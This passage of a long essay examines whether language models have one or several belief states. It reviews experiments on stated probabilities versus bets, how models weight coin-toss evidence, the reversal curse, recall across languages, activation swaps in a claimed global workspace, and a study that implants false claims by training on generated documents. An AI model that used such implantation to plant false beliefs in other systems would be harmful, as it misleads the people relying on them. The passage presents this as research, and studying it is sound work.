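Friedman and Duede ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models said whether to ban single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated such issues or read about them, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without mentioning belief. To count belief states, however, we need a hypothesis about belief that behaviour could refute.

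### Sixteen questions about each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test the hypothesis that a model's single degree of belief in an uncertain proposition explains both its stated probabilities and its choices. They use 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's details and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the werewolves hiding among them, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average.

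For each case, Smolin and Wilder sent the model 16 separate prompts. Each contained all the information about the case and asked for reasoning before the answer. For a patient, the prompts were:

- Three questions about how likely the disease is, which the model answers with a number, one of five ranges, or one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
- One plain decision about whether to screen the patient.
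- Four decisions with a stated threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%".
- Four decisions with stated costs, such as a missed case being four times as bad as an unnecessary screening.
- Four bets, such as winning 4 points if the patient has the disease and losing 1 point otherwise.

The last three groups match. If z is the probability of disease, the bet gains on average when 4z is greater than 1 − z, or when z is above 20%. The same calculation applies to the costs.

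Smolin and Wilder then looked for one number z per case that would predict all 16 answers. For the decisions, they assumed that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z),

where a = 1 means that the model takes the action, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). Each decision prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case in the domain. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, so this ratio fixes the cut-off. The slope β, which has to be positive, determines how sharply behaviour changes there. With a cut-off of 20%, the formula gives these probabilities of acting:

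| z | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.88 | more than 0.999 |

The formula for decoding z has to be simple, because with an arbitrarily complicated formula, a single number could encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder also assumed that the model's numerical answers scatter around z, which puts z on the scale of stated probabilities.

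*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds the condition that a valid report of a belief should contain all the information relevant to the decision. Suppose a model says "20%" about many patients but recommends screening for only some of them. If the patients it picks turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, its choices draw on information that the 20% leaves out. Smolin and Wilder ran this check on z instead of the stated figure and found that, in highly capable models, z left out very little of this information.

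They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they worked out z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker models did much worse, so the hypothesis can fail the test, as Friedman and Duede require.

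Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two numbers instead of one, and replacing the straight line with more flexible curves. Neither change detectably improved the predictions. If a capable model had separate degrees of belief for reporting and betting, and the two varied independently from patient to patient, the second number should have helped.

### A second credence function that the formula could hide

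The formula could not detect a second credence function whose log-odds always differed from the first's by the same amount, because α absorbs any constant shift. Suppose a model halves its odds whenever it bets, so that a reported probability of 50% becomes 33.3%. A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 breaks even at 33.3%, but the model would accept it only when its reported probability was at least 50%. The formula would fit this behaviour perfectly, with a single z and a cut-off of 50% for that bet.

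Weaker models often had higher cut-offs for bets. Risk aversion could also explain this, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such effects are irrational.

A stricter test goes some way towards excluding a hidden shift. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate values of α and β with shared ones:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the cut-off that the prompt implies. They fitted this to two of the three types of decision and predicted the third. A model that halved its odds only when betting would make these predictions less accurate. For the most capable models, the formula still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, even when the test cases also came from a new domain. The cut-offs of GPT-5.6 Terra were close to the ones in its instructions. In the best models, then, thresholds, costs and bets don't seem to be access conditions with separate credence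 functions.

### What reasoning adds

One might object that the 16 answers agree only because the model reads the same facts each time. Two doctors who trained together and read the same notes would also tend to agree, so an observer could predict one doctor's decisions from the other's estimates, even though each doctor has their own beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment bears on this. They chose 30 cases in each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, without asking for a number. From each of the five pieces of reasoning, they then sampled five stated probabilities. Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers to the same case that followed different reasoning. Shared reasoning typically explained about half the variance within a case. If a model's answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage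 points, for example, about 7 points would come from which reasoning it had written and another 7 from what happened afterwards. (The two combine to 10 because variances add, and standard deviations don't.)

In a second version, the models answered all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder could predict some of a model's decisions from probabilities it had given after different reasoning about the same case, but predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the probabilities and decisions followed the same reasoning. Some of the agreement between reports and decisions therefore comes from a view that one virtual instance has reached and another hasn't, rather than from the facts of the case.

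These branches all have the same information about the patient, unlike the two instances that heard conflicting reports about the museum. Under Elga and Rayo's model, the branches could still have a common starting point if each noticed different things while thinking, as Watson does when he examines Moriarty's bet. But after reasoning, they have different degrees of belief and act on them, so they no longer share a belief state.

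### One proposition at a time

Each z is a degree of belief in a single proposition, either that a patient has a disease or that a player is guilty. Even a perfect fit therefore wouldn't show that the model's credences in different propositions are consistent with each other.

Smolin and Wilder ask about one player per case, so their test can't detect whether a model's credences about different players are inconsistent with each other. In one of the Werewolf games, for example, the player Alex is not a werewolf and knows that exactly two of the six other living players are, so Alex's credences that each of them is a werewolf must add up to 2. Suppose a model in Alex's position gave each player a probability of 50% and made all its decisions accordingly. The formula would fit with z = 0.5 each time, but the credences would add up to 3. A bookmaker could sell the model a 50-cent ticket on each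 player that pays $1 if that player is a werewolf, and would collect $3 but pay out only $2.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for this kind of fault. They collected models' forecasts of logically related events in stock returns and computed the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against those forecasts. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and more so when the events had richer logical relations. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse.

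No single coherent credence function could have assigned exactly these probabilities, so a model can give a usable degree of belief for each proposition without having a coherent set of them. The result doesn't show that the probabilities came from several coherent functions, because random variation or poor arithmetic would also give the bookmaker a profit.

### How firmly a model holds an answer

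Under conditionalization, a credence function also fixes how an agent responds to evidence. Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both initially considered every rate of heads equally likely, both now give heads on the next toss a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first observer moves to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51.

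Their credence functions differed before that toss. The first observer gave two heads in a row a probability of 0.30, and the second gave it 0.26. But asking only about the next toss would not have revealed the difference.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) count two states as the same belief only if they agree in every readout, both now and after the same new evidence. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) applies a related criterion to belief states in the engineers' sense, where two histories with the same belief state share every future. Researchers can test for this by changing the history and observing the model's decisions. Decoding the activations can't replace this test, because the activations can still contain a distinction that no longer affects the model's decisions.

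The criterion is hard to apply in full because nobody can try every future. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) groups two internal states when researchers can't distinguish them using a sample of later tasks. The result depends on the model, the layer, the tasks researchers choose, and how large a difference they ignore. Li and colleagues use a simple set of futures, further tosses of the same coin, for which probability theory gives an exact answer.

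They separate the content of a belief, which is what the model predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. They measure the weight as follows:

1. Give the model information about a coin that conveys a proportion π of heads.
2. Add m new tosses, normally 16, with a proportion κ of heads.
3. Read the model's new prediction, p.
4. Repeat this with other proportions and fit the line p = c + aπ + Sκ. The slope a measures how much the old information still counts, and S measures how much the new tosses count.
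5. Calculate the weight, w = m · a/S.

For an ideal observer, w equals the number of tosses behind the belief. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, her prediction is (1 + 64π + 16κ)/82, so a is 64/82, S is 16/82, and w is 16 × 64/16 = 64. If a model shrank all its answers towards 50%, a and S would shrink by the same factor, so w would stay the same.

### Two readouts of the same coin

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave the models information about coin tosses in several forms, including a record of every toss in order, a count of heads and tails, and a rate of heads reported by a source. In the six smaller models, they could measure the prediction in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to "H" as the next item after the words "Next outcome:". The estimate is the model's answer when asked how many heads to expect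 in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads is on the next toss.

An ideal observer would derive all of these from one credence function. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were inconsistent with one another. The table shows how far each prediction followed the information before any new tosses, from 0 (no response) to 1 (followed completely).

| Information | Continuation | Estimate: heads in 100 tosses | Estimate: chance of heads on the next toss |
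|---|---|---|---|
| Record of 64 tosses | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Rate reported by a source | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The model's continuation depended on the record and not on the reported rate, while its estimate of heads in 100 tosses depended mostly on the reported rate and only slightly on the record. The wording explains part of this difference, since the record affected the estimate more when the question was about the next toss.

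Working through the evidence first was also enough for some models to follow it closely. Qwen3-8B's estimate of heads in 100 tosses followed the record at 0.20 without counting, and at 0.96 after the model had counted the heads in writing. Counting helped Llama-3.1-8B much less. The estimate from the larger Qwen3.8-27B followed the record at 0.97 without counting.

### What 64 tosses are worth

The models also weighted their evidence differently from an ideal observer. Li and colleagues compared records and summaries of 64 tosses after which a model's estimates for the next toss were within 2 percentage points of each other. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved about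 equally far after both.

Across all nine models and both questions, 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 observations as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. These are the weights for four of the models:

| Model | Heads in 100: record | Heads in 100: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
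| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The larger models' weights were no closer to 64. The three largest models treated a record and a summary alike when asked about the next toss, but they gave both too little weight.

The errors almost disappeared when Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reason before answering. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked out a proportion from the total, and 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 observations in either form. When a model miscounted the record, its answer nearly always followed the wrong count, as Qwen3.8-27B's did in 179 of the 183 cases where the wrong and correct counts led to different answers.

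Results for commercial models were mixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning users can't switch off, gave both forms a weight of 66. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave both 58 to 64 with reasoning switched off, although it still reasoned on about 5% of the prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, gave a weight of 67 to 72 to a record but only 39 to 49 to a summary. Li and colleagues saw only these models' replies, so they couldn't tell whether the weight came from the answer itself or from earlier computation.

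Li and colleagues suggest that the open-weight models estimate the weight of the evidence behind an answer afresh from the text each time, rather than keeping a count of it. Two further experiments on Llama-3.1-8B support this. When the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a record from all the text after the record, the continuation kept about a third of its content and slightly less than a third of its weight. The first 48 tosses had been visible when the model processed the last 16, so it apparently had to attend directly to the earlier tosses to use them.

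Li and colleagues also changed the activations once, at the end of a record, so that the model predicted what it would have predicted from a different record. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of this change remained, compared with 42% of the difference between two real records. A passage about a library, without tosses, did not remove the change. An intervention can therefore produce the right answer without producing a belief that responds normally to evidence. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, a similar change lasted at least as well as the real difference, so the explanation may not apply to every architecture. Li and colleagues had also fixed seven predictions before testing the larger local models. The predictions about what affects weight held in five of six cases, but those about the form of the effect held in only three of eight.

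### Whether the two experiments conflict

Smolin and Wilder find that one number predicts a capable model's answers, while Li and colleagues find that a model can behave differently later even when the evidence and its answer are the same. Both experiments include Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, but Smolin and Wilder always prompt the model to reason before answering, whereas Li and colleagues' main results come from direct answers. When Li and colleagues allowed reasoning, the difference between a record and a summary nearly disappeared.

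Smolin and Wilder also never add evidence to a case. A model might give two patients the same 20% chance of disease. It might have extensive information about one patient, but know little about the other and use 20% because it is a typical rate. All 16 answers could be the same for both patients, since the right threshold decisions and bets depend only on the current probability. But a laboratory result could change one probability much more than the other. A single z can therefore describe the probability perfectly without showing how much evidence supports it.

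By Stalnaker's criterion, Smolin and Wilder's results give no reason to posit a second belief state behind the best models' decisions about a single proposition, because one degree of belief explains those decisions well. Llama-3.1-8B's two readouts seem to be better evidence for a second state, but the model's continuation may not be an action guided by belief. The researchers took the continuation as a further line in the user's text and the estimate as the start of the assistant's reply. A person can extend a list of tosses in the style of the earlier entries without expecting the next real toss to match. When Li and colleagues asked models to answer "H or T", the replies followed what a statement had told the models, as Llama's estimate did.

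The difference between a record and a summary doesn't mean that one agent has two belief states either, because each model read the record and the summary in separate conversations. A belief state includes a disposition to revise the belief, so the instances in the two conversations have different states even when they give the same answer, though each instance may have only one.

The effect of the question is harder to reconcile with a single degree of belief. When a source told Qwen3-32B the rate of heads, that information counted as much as 77 observations when the model was asked about 100 tosses, but only 5.5 when it was asked about the next toss. Suppose the source says 75% and 16 new tosses contain 25% heads. If nothing else affected the answers, the model would expect about 66 heads in the next 100 tosses but give heads only a 38% chance on the next one. The model was also told that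 the coin's probability of heads never changes, so no single credence function consistent with this could give both answers.

This conflict occurs within one context, and an observer can identify the access condition in advance. It may disappear when a model reasons for longer, but Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason only about the next toss. The three commercial models gave a reported rate almost the same small weight for both questions. The case for two states is therefore limited to quick answers from some models.

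The access criterion, which concerns what information is available for which task, describes most of these results more naturally. The 64 tosses are in the text throughout, but the amount of evidence is fully available to a model that writes out the counts and only partly available to one that answers at once. An access table would need a row for each condition, though much of the difference could come from one store that is slow to search, like the phone book. The search takes many tokens. After new tosses, a typical answer about a record of 64 used about 1,900 to 11,100, depending on the model.

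Smolin and Wilder's prompts are an easy test by this criterion, because they repeat the relevant facts every time and let the model reason before answering. A harder test would combine the two designs. Researchers could ask the 16 questions about a patient, then add the same laboratory result to every prompt and ask them again with and without reasoning. If one credence function guides all the answers, the result should multiply the odds of disease by the same factor in each. But if the stated probability rose from 20% to 50% while the bets fitted a rise to only 33%, the odds would have quadrupled in the stated probability and doubled in the bets. The two would then have been disposed to respond differently to evidence even when they agreed at 20%.

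## Whether a model can use what it has learned for every question

In the experiments with patients and coins, the prompt contained every fact the models needed. But most of what a model knows comes from training, and the model has to retrieve a fact from its weights before using it. If a fact guides its answers to some questions but not others, the model may have more than one belief state, or it may just be bad at retrieving what it has stored.

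### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Each fact linked a name to a description meant to fit only one person, such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The training data also covered other celebrities in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked questions in both orders and counted the correct answers:

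| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

If the name had come first in training, then the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. This result is less certain because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and the model may have learned to withhold personal information.

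"Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" are true in the same possible worlds, so a single belief state can't include one without the other. (The relation has to be inverted too, since merely swapping the two names can produce a statement that doesn't follow, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out.) The models reverse a fact easily when it is in their context, so they don't lack the logic. They resemble Jack, who can recall Beatrice's flat when given her name but can't do the reverse.

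Newer models still have this problem if they learn a fact in only one direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on several sets of facts, and its accuracy on reversed questions was close to 0%. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on facts in only one direction will score the right answer to a reversed question no higher than the wrong ones.

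Coda-Forno and colleagues reduced the problem by hiding parts of each sentence during training, so that the model sometimes had to predict the first name from the rest. Gemma then answered 45% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the researchers never hid the first name. Even when the method worked, the model's activations for a fact and its reverse were about as different as those for unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the model probably stored two separate entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated link between them. Even if it did store two entries, they would not count as two belief states if they agreed.

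### Stored facts that a model can't recall

The largest models of 2025 had a milder version of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered each of four questions about it most of the time, two in the original direction and two reversed.

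GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. They had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but recalled the rare ones less, often by more than 25 percentage points. Reversed questions were also harder, unless the models could choose from a list of answers. For example, a model that can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may still pick Oasis from a list.

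The list probably helps because the model can start from "Oasis" and use the fact in the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in the same way, since the model can suggest bands and check each one. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't give directly, with the largest gains on rare facts and reversed questions. As with the woman who couldn't think of "dreamt", a store that is hard to search and a second belief state explain these lapses equally well.

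### One language and another

Models also answer some questions correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct founding year for the organisation Kreeda Bharti, 1992, when users ask in Hindi, but often gives the wrong year when they ask in Hebrew. The only Wikipedia article about the organisation is in Hindi.

This could mean that the model has a separate Hebrew belief about the date, or that it is less sure when asked in Hebrew. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by collecting several answers in each language. Suppose the model answers 1992 nine times out of ten in Hindi but only four times out of ten in Hebrew, where its other answers are scattered over many years. A Hindi answer and a Hebrew answer will then match only about 36% of the time, but the most common answer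 is 1992 in both languages. If the most common Hebrew answer were 1975, collecting more answers would make the disagreement clearer.

They tested five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with ten answers to each question. The difference between languages shrank as they combined more answers. By a measure that compares the average meaning of the answers, the combined answers were indistinguishable across languages for about 90% of questions from single-language Wikipedia pages and about 95% of multiple-choice questions that mixed languages. One answer per language can therefore be misleading, even with the randomness switched off. Gemini always gave 1986 for Kreeda Bharti with randomness off, but its answers at the normal setting averaged 1991.7.

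Other experiments found stronger barriers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that learned facts in English after researchers had removed the relevant people and things from its Persian training data. It scored 39.9% for transferring the facts to Persian, so most remained unavailable in that language. According to *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a network can learn to organise two languages in similar ways without any shared tokens, but facts learned in one still don't become available in the other.

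The barrier seems to depend largely on the writing system. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports no significant gap between languages that share a script, after controlling for question difficulty. Accuracy was 13% lower between languages with different scripts. One cause was that the models failed to match names across scripts, and teaching them to reason about transliteration narrowed the gap considerably.

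When a fact transfers weakly or not at all to a second language, the model usually has neither an answer nor a stable conflicting belief in that language. These failures therefore don't meet the first condition for a second belief state, which is that the agent's confident choices conflict.

### False claims that researchers implant

Conflict is more likely when researchers train a model to believe something that contradicts what it already knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer rejected a move to another tour. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

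The researchers compared three methods. They put the claim in a persuasive prompt, edited selected weights, or trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They then measured how deeply the model believed the claim in three ways:

- Generality: whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use the higher temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
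- Robustness: whether the claim survives an instruction to answer from first principles, a request to find errors in a text that assumes it, and a debate with another model.
- Internal representation: whether truth probes treat the claim like a true statement.

Editing a model's weights often taught it one consequence of a claim but not the others. Putting the claim in a prompt made the model use it in other tasks, and a standard truth probe usually classified the claim as true, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. This behavior looks more like accepting a claim for a purpose than believing it, and the probe didn't distinguish the two.

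Training on documents worked best. The models used most claims in distantly related tasks and defended them in debate. In a similar experiment with Qwen 3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference. A stricter probe on a smaller Llama model still distinguished most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, though it missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe may detect something unusual about the training documents.

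With the claim about gravity, the model used the inverse-cube law when it solved physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An observer can tell in advance which of these tasks the model is doing. An indexing problem alone wouldn't explain the two responses, because they conflict.

Of the failures in this section, this is the best candidate for a second belief state, but it is not a clear case. Asking the model to find what is false in a text implies that something in it is false, which gives the model a reason to doubt the law. To test whether the instruction explains the answer, researchers could ask the model to look for errors in a text that states the correct law. If the model then called the inverse-square law false, it would be responding to the instruction. They would also need to check whether the conflict remains when the model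 sees both of its answers together.

### Training that spreads to other answers

If each type of question had its own belief state, training on one type should leave the others unchanged. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. It used a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy that a person's core belief about themselves shapes their immediate reactions, memories, explanations and ways of coping.

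The researchers trained separate versions of each model on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions for each version expressed one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians and, for each situation, took the most probable of six replies as the model's choice. They focused on five kinds of question that the training had not covered, including how the person copes and why the event happened.

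Before training, the models chose replies expressing each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. A more negative or positive tone explained only part of this increase. Among replies with the right tone, 46% to 52% expressed the trained belief, compared with 33% if tone were all that mattered. The training also affected answers to factual questions. On those that both versions could answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the "capable" one.

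The change also carried over to other personas. During training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no persona description, the shift was 44% to 88% as large as with the training prompt. The personas therefore shared at least some of what the training had changed.

It is less clear that the models acquired a belief about themselves, because their judgments about other people changed by similar amounts. When the researchers corrected for how probable each reply was when no particular situation was given, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief, so the model had mostly learned to prefer certain kinds of reply whatever the situation. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and they didn't test how the models react to contrary evidence.

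This kind of spread is compatible with the reversal curse, because a general attitude can affect any reply, while a reversed question requires the model to find one particular name.

### A shared workspace

A model could combine separately stored facts if each fact, once retrieved, were available for any task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that Claude models have a set of internal representations that work this way. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, compares them to the thoughts that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

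For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They averaged over 1,000 texts to find directions that work in many contexts. They could then exchange two concepts by swapping the activation's components along two directions and leaving everything else unchanged.

After researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. The same kind of swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the workspace before the swap.

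Some tasks ignored the workspace. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

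The model also kept track of line length when it continued a text, although no number appeared in the workspace. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, a number did appear, and swapping it changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke its lines. This resembles the patient who can put a card through a slot but can't describe the slot's angle. However, the intervention caused the mismatch between the model's answer and its line breaks, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model normally has two beliefs about the length.

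The workspace can do some of what merging does in Stalnaker's theory. To answer how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a model must combine the information that the animal is a spider with the information that spiders have eight legs, much as Marta combines what she knows to work out that the match is off. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the workspace, the model answered six. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give the intended answer 70% of the time. When the researchers strongly suppressed the workspace, the model answered almost none of these questions correctly, though it could still classify text.

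But merging applies to everything in two belief states, whereas the workspace usually has only about 25 directions active at once. The experiments also don't show that the model checks whether the contents of the workspace are consistent. Swapping "France" for "China" changes which country the model is thinking about, without changing what it believes about either. Finally, the workspace can't use a fact the model has failed to retrieve. This may be why a model can reverse a fact in its context but not one in its weights, although the researchers didn't test this.

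### Whether every prompt adds another state

Models have trouble with reversed questions, unfamiliar scripts and rare facts, and they do better when they can recognise the answer or reason first. An observer who knows how a model learned a fact can predict many of its failures before asking. This regularity helps answer Norby's objection that separate belief states only restate an agent's behaviour, which would be hard to answer if every prompt format needed its own state.

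These conditions still don't divide a model's knowledge into separate belief states. With two directions, four scripts, recall or recognition, and reasoning or no reasoning, a table of when a model can use a fact would already have 32 rows. The table would also have to specify which rows apply to each fact, because that depends on how the model learned the fact. GPT-3 could answer questions about one group of invented celebrities when the question began with the name, and about the other group when it began with the description.

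Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that models recall facts best under conditions like those in which they learned them. This rule accounts for the effects of direction and language on recall, and probably the effect of rarity too, since rare facts appear in fewer forms. It requires only one body of information and an imperfect way of searching it.

A single belief state that the model searches poorly explains the data as well as several states do when wrong answers are scattered, when the model can recognise the right answer, or when it can reach that answer by reasoning. Several states explain the data better when the model confidently and consistently gives one answer in one kind of task and an incompatible answer in another. Of the results here, only the conflict over gravity comes close to this pattern.

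The evidence therefore favours a small number of belief states for what a model has learned in training. One state covers most of the failures, and a second may be useful when training has implanted a claim that contradicts something the model knew well. This conclusion is provisional, because the behavioural tests of implanted claims used one claim at a time. Researchers could implant ten such claims and see whether the model uses all of them when it solves problems and rejects all of them when it criticises texts. If it does, two states would be enough for all ten, but if each claim divided the model's behaviour differently, the number of states would grow with the number of claims.
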